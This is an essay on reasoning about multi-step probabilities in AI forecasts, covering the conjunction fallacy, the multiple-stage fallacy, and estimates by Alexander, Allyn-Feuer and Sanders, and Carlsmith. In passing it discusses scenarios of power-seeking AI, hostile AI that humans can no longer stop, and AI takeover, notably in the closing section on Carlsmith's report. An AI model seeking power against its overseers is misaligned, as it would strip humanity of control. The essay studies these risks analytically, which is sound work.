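In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published a list of his forecasts in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a different test from Aschenbrenner's. He gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also forecast the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of all knowledge work, and gave a 25% chance that it would be under three years and a 50% chance that it would be under ten.

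One reader offered a bet at three to one, arguing that if there was a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, there should be a 25% chance that employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of that year. This gave the later event the same probability as the earlier one. Another reader, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, objected that the two forecasts had to be combined, which gave a 1/16 chance of AI replacing half of knowledge work by 2030. A third also got about 6%, but was not sure that the odds "actually multiply that way".

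Multiplying the two 25% probabilities gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or 6.25%. This is the chance of one particular route, in which AGI comes by the end of 2027 and the gap is under three years. The calculation holds only if the chance of a short gap is still 25% when AGI comes that early.

But the claim was about half of knowledge work by 2030, which could also happen in other ways. AGI might arrive in 2028 and spread in eighteen months, or arrive in early 2027 and take three and a half years to spread. Including such cases gives a total of roughly 8%, assuming that the two forecasts are independent and that each of Alexander's probabilities is spread evenly over its period. The first 25% for AGI then falls between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, and the next 25% between then and the end of 2034. AGI by the end of 2027 contributes about 6.9%, since some gaps longer than three years still end in time,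 and AGI between 2028 and 2030 contributes another 1.3%. Any other spread would still give at least 1/16 if the forecasts are independent.

The same calculation shows why adding up early dates is misleading. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that AI does half of knowledge work less than three years after AGI. Adding three years to 2027 gives 2030, but his figures imply about an 8% chance, not 25%, that AI does half of knowledge work by then.

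Independence is the less likely of the two conditions to hold. The two marginal figures alone allow the early route any probability from 0% to 25%. Alexander expects that AI could increasingly organise its own adoption as it approaches superintelligence, so if AGI arrives by 2027, it may well also spread fast. If the chance of a short gap in that case were 40%, for illustration, the early route would have a probability of 10%. However, he attributes much of the chance of a long gap to regulation, and AGI by 2027 would give regulators little time to adapt, which could make a long gap more likely. He did not publish the probability of a short gap given AGI by 2027, so readers cannot calculate the early route's probability from his post.

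A published simulation shows how much a conditional probability can differ from an unconditional one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate programming and how fast progress will be afterwards. In 17% of all its runs, research accelerates at least as sharply as in the group's earlier, faster model. Among runs where a superhuman programmer appears in 2027, the share is 35%. Multiplying the chance of a 2027 arrival by 17% instead of 35% would therefore give about half the simulation's probability that both events happen. However, the link between them is partly an assumption the modellers built in, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, doubts it. He thinks a later arrival might bring faster acceleration because much more computing power would be available by then.

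In a footnote, Alexander adds that his forecasts assume no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause in AI research. To remove this condition, a reader would have to multiply by the chance that neither happens in time. Elsewhere in the Astral Codex Ten post, he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point when humans could no longer stop a hostile AI, which he expects around 2040. The chance of a pause before 2030 must be lower, so multiplying by 60% would reduce the forecast too much.

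Alexander considers a similar multiplication. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, and a 40% chance of a pause would seem to reduce that to 12% (20% × 60%). He doesn't make this reduction, partly because he thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were already heading for a good outcome, and partly because it would mostly postpone the danger. The 12% would be right only if a pause were equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds and always prevented the catastrophe. He guesses that his true figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% once he allows for one, and he rounds both to 20%.

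## Why a detailed forecast seems more likely than it is

Adding a link to a chain can never raise its joint probability, yet people often find the longer story more believable. The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people for this error with dozens of problems.

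The best-known example concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Even so, 89% of undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked it higher, as did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability.

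Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" matches her better than "bank teller" does, even though it describes fewer women.

They then tried to make the error harder to make. When 142 students saw only the two statements, 85% still chose the longer one. The error rate fell to 57% when the shorter statement was reworded to say that it applied whether or not Linda was a feminist, and to 56% when people were asked which statement they would rather bet on. In one version, given to graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, most people answered correctly, but 36% still made the mistake.

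### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone. It was over three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together, even though that forecast required more to happen.

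Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. If Soviet troops entered Poland, a break in US-Soviet relations would seem quite likely, and this raises people's estimate of both happening, even though the invasion itself is improbable. Aschenbrenner's readers can make the same mistake if they are sure that Washington would take control of a superintelligence. They may carry that confidence over to the whole chain, including the steps needed to build the superintelligence.

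Adding a motive to an event can make it seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students read about Mr P., a meek businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of possible conclusions from a police investigation of him. For one group, the possibilities included that he had killed one of his employees, and 23% ranked this as more likely than that he was a drug addict. For another group, the same possibility included a motive, that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked it as more likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, adding a motive has the most effect when the motive is plausible but does not come to mind immediately. The Chinese spies in Aschenbrenner's account may have this effect. "The government takes over the laboratories after discovering Chinese spies" could seem more likely to a reader than "the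 government takes over the laboratories", even though the second includes the first and every other route to a takeover.

The Istanbul result does not show which group was wrong. Reading about Poland may have alerted the second group to a danger the first had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. Similarly, a reader of *Situational Awareness* may learn of a route to a government takeover she had never considered, and she would be right to raise her estimate of a takeover. But her estimate for that route still cannot exceed her estimate for a takeover by any route.

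### Several convincing stories at once

A person can follow the conjunction rule and still overestimate the probability of a chain. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier experiments, by Maya Bar-Hillel and others, in which people's estimates for compound events were generally higher than the chain rule gives. Suppose someone gives one event a probability of 80%, and a second event 70% if the first happens. The probability of both is then 56%. An estimate of 65% looks cautious because it is lower than both 80% and 70%, but it is still too high.

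Judging likelihood by imagining scenarios also favours success over failure. If a plan works only when a series of likely steps all go well, its success is easy to imagine as one story. Its failure may be just as probable, but it can happen in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story covers them all. Aschenbrenner's chain could likewise fail because of a shortage of training text or chips, a cautious president, or something nobody has thought of.

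People also tend to assign an event a higher probability when it is broken into parts. In an experiment that Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, one group put the probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart attacks, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored political experts' predictions for two decades, found a similar effect in geopolitical forecasts. In experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts divided a country's possible futures into more and more detailed scenarios and judged the probability of each. The details made each scenario easier to believe, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were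 usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities more than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea.

Suppose a reader studies three well-written accounts of the coming decade. In the first, Aschenbrenner's whole chain comes true. In the second, AI progress stalls, and in the third, companies build AGI and keep control of it. She gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 40% (these numbers are also invented). At most one account can be true, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but hers add up to 130%. Scaling them down to total 100% lowers Aschenbrenner's chain from 50% to 38%, and it should fall further if she leaves room for futures that none of the three describes. A reader who knows only his account never sees this total, so she has no sign that 50% may be too high.

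Tetlock's experts also tended to forget that their worldview might be wrong. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, explains that a consistent forecaster would estimate how likely an event is if her theory is right and if it is wrong, then weigh the two estimates. Few of the experts did this without prompting.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer thought that many of the supposed errors were sensible answers to a different question. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or credible. Participants also assume that an experimenter who describes Linda at length wants them to use the description, which would be irrelevant if "probable" were meant mathematically.

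Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements about Linda and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know it. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. Only seven of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common explanation was "possibility". Other students were asked how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and three of 23 did in another. When the researchers kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that a randomly chosen one fitted each description, the error rate rose again to 67%.

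Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that counting helps mainly when the same person sees both statements and can notice that one group contains the other. When they showed the two statements to different participants, the average estimate was still higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Hertwig suspected that some participants took "and" to include everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues.

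Hertwig and Kahneman tested their disagreement in three joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. They compared "bank tellers and feminists" with the clumsier "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig expected the second wording to remove the ambiguity, and the conjunction effect with it, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test online with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

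| Experiment | Other groups to judge | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2001) | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second (2001) | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third (2001) | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Replication (2021) | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, where participants also judged other groups, such as high school teachers. Hertwig's held in the second, where they judged Linda against a single description. Neither man had expected this difference in design to affect the result. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people overcome the effect under some conditions. The replication used the second experiment's set-up, but this time estimates for both phrases were roughly double the estimate for bank tellers, so the ambiguity of "and" made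 no visible difference.

The effect did not appear for every character. The same participants read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. In the replication they estimated that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 in 100 were Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the rule. The conjunction fallacy is real, but it depends on the story and on how the question is asked. Error rates near 90% come from problems that Tversky and Kahneman designed to provoke the fallacy, and they said that such problems cannot show how common it is in daily life.

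These objections apply less to the Istanbul test than to the Linda problem. The forecasters chose from a scale of percentages, so they probably did not take "probability" to mean a good story. It would also be odd to read "and" as "or" in a statement about an invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so those who saw only the suspension could not have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion. But the estimates were all tiny, and a threefold gap at 0.14% is no reason to expect a threefold gap for a forecast that readers consider 30% likely.

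A result that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 may be the most useful one for readers of forecasts. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When students were asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% made this error, and the rate fell to 11% among those who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A reader of Aschenbrenner could likewise imagine 100 ways the decade might go, count those in which each link holds, and only then count those in which all five do.

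### The most likely path

This does not show that Aschenbrenner committed the conjunction fallacy. He presents his story as the single most likely scenario, which can still be unlikely and usually becomes less likely as its author adds steps.

Suppose a story has five steps with two possible outcomes each, and the favoured outcome at each step has a 60% chance, whatever happened before. The path that takes the favoured outcome every time has a probability of 0.6^5, or about 8%. The table compares it with the other 31 paths.

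| Departures from the favoured path | Number of paths | Chance of each path | Chance of all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.8% | 8% |
| One | 5 | 5.2% | 26% |
| Two | 10 | 3.5% | 35% |
| Three | 10 | 2.3% | 23% |
| Four | 5 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Five | 1 | 1.0% | 1% |

The favoured path is more likely than any other single path, so calling it the most likely scenario would be accurate. Events still have a 92% chance of departing from it at least once, and the most likely number of departures is two.

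An author who picks the most likely outcome at each step can miss the most likely path. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it does, the government takes control, the companies keep control, or the two share it. These outcomes are equally likely, so each of the three paths has a 20% chance overall. The path in which AGI does not arrive by then has a 40% chance and ends there. An author working step by step chooses AGI first, because 60% is more than 40%, and ends up with a path that is half as likely as the one without AGI.

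The ranking also depends on how finely the author divides the alternatives. If she splits the future without AGI into three equally likely cases (a shortage of data, of chips or of money), each gets about 13%, and the AGI stories rank above them again. So "the single most likely scenario" has no definite meaning until the author lists the other scenarios.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of about 50 pages published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare that it was the team's best guess "at each moment" of the most likely continuation. But in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, his co-author Eli Lifland said that listing the likeliest event at each point could leave too few surprises. For example, if an extraordinary event has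 a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the likelier outcome will never include it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 1 − 0.97^60, or about 84%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such events, though he noted that critics could then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

### Why write a detailed scenario at all

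Lifland accepts that adding detail makes a scenario less likely. He said the team aimed to make the scenario "as plausible as possible" for the amount of detail it had chosen to include. The team wrote what it thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI systems would share human goals and how far the government would get involved, then filled in details it knew were improbable. For example, it had to give the AI systems specific goals, and Lifland recalled giving the team's choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any real future will contain many unlikely details, so a story without them would not be more realistic.

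A detailed forecast does give other people something definite to disagree with. Lifland had found plenty of general talk about AI takeover but few attempts to work out how it would happen. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, told Patel that one aim was simply to have a concrete scenario. Writing one can also expose gaps in the writers' thinking. The team tried for some time to write an ending in which the world slowed AI down long enough to make it safe, even if making it safe proved very hard. They could not make the international politics believable, which Lifland considers a valuable discovery. They published two endings, one disastrous and one hopeful, partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

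Tversky and Kahneman made a similar case for detail in 1983. They suggested that a statement's value depends on how much the listener would learn from it if it were true, weighted by the probability that it is true. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be worth more than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. By that standard, Aschenbrenner's chain could be worth reading even if it is improbable, because officials can learn from it what to watch for and in what order.

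Lifland values scenarios because they feel "more pressing or real" than abstract arguments, but that feeling can mislead readers about how likely the scenarios are. Detailed scenarios are also hard to revise. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved later by the time *AI 2027* came out, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes to the timing.

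Some details matter less to a forecast than they seem to. In his 2024 interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner described a training cluster drawing one gigawatt in 2026, another drawing ten gigawatts in 2028, and a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 that would use over 20% of American electricity production. These figures make compute growth easy to picture, but his chain does not depend on them. If companies trained their models on more efficient chips that needed half the power, link 1 could still hold. A reader can set such details aside and judge the five links. However, if the links are judged poorly, multiplying their probabilities can give a result that is too low.

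## Why multiplying many steps can give too low a number

In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. His team compared Trump to earlier candidates who had faded, such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann (Morris 2016, in Fortune). Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: an early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the gathering of delegates, and an endgame in which the party might still block him. He got the 2% by giving Trump a 50% chance at each stage (HotAir, *Donald Trump's six stages of doom*, 2015). The exact product is 0.5^6, or 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

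Silver himself decided that his number had been wrong, although a single miss does not prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. In a passage from his May 2016 essay *How I Acted Like A Pundit And Screwed Up On Donald Trump*, quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he says that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Raising each of the six stages from 50% to 70% would have given about 12% (0.7^6). Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver that the lack of a real statistical model was part of the problem, and added that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time. If so, part of Silver's mistake was guessing when he could have looked at the data.

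Yudkowsky had already described the general mistake in March 2016, before the contest was over. He called it the multiple-stage fallacy, which means getting too low a probability by splitting an event into many steps and multiplying poorly judged probabilities. In his view, people who do this forget to judge each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, avoid probabilities near 100%, and overlook other ways the event could happen.

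### Judging later steps as if nothing had happened

When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but betting markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined Trump as he was in August 2015 trying to collect delegates. If Trump had already won a string of primaries, he was probably a stronger candidate than he had seemed the summer before.

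A small model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. In August 2015 a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that Trump is a passing fad, with a 40% chance of surviving each stage, and a 20% chance that he is a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90%, or 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chance of passing the next stage rises.

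| Stage | Chance of passing, given earlier successes | Chance of getting this far | Chance of getting this far at 50% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% | 1.6% |

Her forecast is seven times as high as Silver's, although they agree about the first stage. In her model, once Trump has passed four stages, he has a 72% chance of passing the last two, which is close to the markets' estimate. Other invented numbers would give a different result, but any serious doubt about the candidate's strength will raise the figures for the later stages.

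Yudkowsky thinks knowing the rule is not enough, because people change their minds much less over an imagined success than over one they see. Readers of Aschenbrenner have the same difficulty with link 5. To judge it assuming AGI arrives by the end of 2027, a reader has to picture officials who have watched AI systems learn to do a researcher's whole job, but it is easier to picture the officials she sees on the news today.

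### Avoiding numbers near 100%

If Trump had a 74% chance of passing both remaining stages, his chance at each must have been high. Yudkowsky suggested roughly 90% for gathering the delegates and 80% for the convention after that. He wrote that without a market to cite, such numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to people who have read that forecasts made with 90% confidence often fail more than 10% of the time.

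If people won't give any step a probability above some ceiling, adding steps can make almost any event look improbable. An event that depends on ten steps, each with a true conditional probability of 97%, has a 74% chance of happening. A ceiling of 90% per step limits the estimate to 35%, and a ceiling of 80% limits it to 11%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore write a long list of steps and let cautious readers fill in the probabilities.

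The same caution can make a chain look too likely. Someone who never goes below 10% will give 10% to a step with a 1% chance, and if the other steps are judged correctly, the result will be ten times too high. Avoiding extreme numbers therefore gives too low an answer mainly when most of the steps are nearly certain. One of Aschenbrenner's steps, compute growth, may well be nearly certain by now, since a reader in late 2026 has more than two years of extra data on it. A middling probability may be accurate for the other steps.

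### Steps that were never necessary

A product of steps is also too low if the event can happen without one of them. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, which never took place because Trump had already gathered enough delegates. Yudkowsky didn't think the error had done much harm to Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

In Aschenbrenner's case it affects only estimates of a state takeover by itself, since the whole chain needs every link.

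### Is it a fallacy?

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman listed around 30 things that could go wrong, gave each a probability, and concluded that success was unlikely. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

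Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated each probability on the assumption that nothing earlier had gone wrong, as he had said in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a revived person as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He had considered physical revival as another route but gave it less than a 0.1% chance, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

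He did accept that it is hard to imagine having really seen every earlier step succeed, and he called this a reason to take such estimates less seriously. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post explained the difficulty using Kaufman's figures, which gave about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If something so unlikely happened, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also have a better chance of developing the technology to revive people. With 30 steps, a forecaster can hardly rethink every later figure to account for the success of every earlier step.

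Kaufman thinks the method is usually a good one. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will get through a "conversion funnel", the steps between, say, seeing an advertisement and buying the product, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. Another commenter, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team that Philip Tetlock helped lead, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

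The comparison with funnels supports multiplying the steps more than it supports the guesses being multiplied. A shop can count how many of the customers who put a product in their basket went on to pay for it, so its figures are conditional from the start. Forecasters have to guess how likely a country that reaches AGI is to go on to an intelligence explosion, because they have no past cases to count.

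Others objected to calling the method a fallacy. The chain rule is a theorem, and some people have joked about a "multiple-stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the rule is false. The name also makes it easy to dismiss an estimate for having many steps, without showing that any of its probabilities is wrong. Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had given only two examples, and he asked for more. His objection is fair, since one of the two was a forecast about cryonics that nobody can check yet.

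### The opposite error, with lists of alternatives

A similar mistake can make an estimate too high when people list ways an event could happen. If ten separate causes each have a 1% chance of producing the event, the total cannot exceed 10%. Someone who is unwilling to give any possibility less than 5% could add them up to 50%.

Kaufman found a version of this in his first cryonics model, which had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for reasons he had not named. He later removed most of that allowance. When a forecast requires every step to succeed, exaggerating each small chance of failure makes overall success look too unlikely.

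Writers usually say that something could happen in many ways and leave the reader to conclude that it is likely, rather than explicitly adding up the probabilities. Aschenbrenner partly does this in his case for a state takeover, where he mentions Chinese spies, AI that helps novices make bioweapons, AI that hacks critical systems, and the danger of letting chief executives control a powerful weapon. Suppose a reader gives each of these a 20% chance of leading to a takeover. Adding them gives 80%, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a takeover is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. If each would work only on a president who was already willing to intervene, the total could be as low as 20%. A reader could easily overestimate the probability of the last step in this way while underestimating the probability of the whole chain.

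### Experiments on breaking a question into parts

Most experiments on people used lists of alternatives, such as Tversky and Koehler's causes of death and Tetlock's possible futures. They did not test what happens when people multiply the probabilities of a series of required steps.

A more direct test used AI models as the forecasters. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four language models 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They asked each question with 38 different prompts, one of which was a plain request for a probability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores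 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives results for the plain request and six other prompts.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score (minus is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Frequency-based reasoning | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Time decomposition | 43.7% | 16.2 points | −0.008 |
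| Event decomposition | 46.0% | 16.7 points | +0.007 |
| Fermi estimate | 45.6% | 17.2 points | +0.008 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before, and a Fermi estimate breaks a hard question into factors that are easier to guess. The only statistically significant difference in the table was the harm from the Bayesian reasoning prompt. That prompt encouraged the models to update their probabilities on evidence, roughly as Yudkowsky wants forecasters to do, and it made their forecasts more extreme and less accurate.

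Breaking events into parts did not reliably improve the models' forecasts. Their average forecast was slightly higher with event decomposition than with the plain request, which is mild evidence against the idea that decomposition always gives low numbers. But many of the questions were simple, such as whether company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and left less room for error than a ten-step forecast about the next 20 years. The models were also weak forecasters by today's standards, with average scores between 0.208 and 0.227.

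### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The best-known use of the method in AI forecasting is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of about 10% to 45%.

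The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI", capped the cost at $25 an hour, and counted only systems already in use on a large scale. This standard is much harder to meet than the one in link 2, because an automated AI researcher doesn't need a robot body and could be worth having at far more than $25 an hour. Each figure in the table is their estimate for 2043, given the steps above it.

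| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
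| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The 16% for running costs lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and thought it 80% likely that AGI would need within four orders of magnitude of that. They judged the computers of 2023 to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. On those assumptions, AGI would probably be cheap enough only if it needed much less computation than a brain.

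In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed the multiple-stage problem, using Silver's forecast as an example. They said they had kept the steps general enough to cover different routes and had tried to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. They thought, for example, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world but would also face a higher risk of war. They also applied the list to 2100, dropping the step about learning speed and raising most of the other figures to 85% or more, and got 41%. This shows that a long list of steps does not have to give a tiny probability, but it doesn't show that the figures for 2043 are right.

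One critic objected that the first five steps are largely parts of a single trend. Better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better control of robots all come from general progress in AI. More chips and power would speed up that progress, which would in turn attract the money to build them. Sanders agreed that such factors were "massively correlated" but said the figures already allowed for the correlation. He would have given the growth of chip production a probability far below 46% if he had not assumed that the earlier steps had happened.

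His reply is correct in principle, but there are signs that the figures don't allow for enough dependence between the steps. The paper treats the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence both that algorithms are missing and that AI learns slowly from real-world experience. If slow learning explains most of the delay, the delay is weaker evidence that algorithms are missing.

War is a clearer case. The 70% chance of avoiding a derailment by war depends heavily on Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. But the earlier steps assume that chip production has already grown massively, and the same critic argued that Taiwan would then matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might be too closely tied to where factories are today. The two forecasters may therefore have made this error even though they had warned readers about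 it.

The paper gives readers a simple way to allow for steps that tend to happen together, by keeping the least likely step's probability and setting the others in the group to 100%. The table applies this to the first five steps, and then to the five derailments as well.

| Treatment | First five steps | Five derailments avoided | Transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all ten figures | 1.1% | 38% | 0.4% |
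| Treat the first five as one step | 16% | 38% | 6% |
| Treat the derailments as one step too | 16% | 70% | 11% |

The result rises 28-fold, from far below the judges' range to just inside it, even though the ten figures have not changed. The two higher results are generous, however, because the rule assumes that the steps in a group always succeed or fail together, and the 16% was an estimate for a world that already had the right algorithms and fast learning. The derailments also have less in common than the first five steps do. An invasion of Taiwan might cause a depression, but a pandemic has little to do with a new law. For a reader who accepts the ten figures as rough guesses, a reasonable estimate is probably above 0.4% and well below 11%.

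The paper also lists ways for progress to be derailed but no equally dramatic ways for it to be rescued. The same critic suggested three: an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, an expensive early AGI that makes the missing scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in the field. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on track, the total probability of transformative AGI by 2043 would be about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. He conceded that rescues are harder than derailments, since a world that is off track may be decades behind. Sanders accepted that the paper had not given such cases an explicit probability and that including them was "very reasonable".

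Since 2023 progress has been fastest on the software steps. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the 60% estimate for the necessary algorithms looks too low. Cheap robots that can do most physical work do not exist yet. No war over Taiwan, severe pandemic or depression has stopped the work so far, though most of the period to 2043 is still to come. Rapid progress in software is also evidence about running costs, robots and investment in chips. Counting the first two steps as certain while leaving the other eight figures unchanged would give 1.7%, but it would ignore this evidence and repeat Silver's mistake.

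### Six premises for a catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy used a shorter list in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, meaning AI that tries to gain or keep power in ways its makers did not intend. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, such systems would cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates. One of them was Aschenbrenner, who wrote his answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), three years before *Situational Awareness*.

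| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 25% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but power-seeking ones | 40% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 65% |
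| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 20% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six | 5% | 0.5% |

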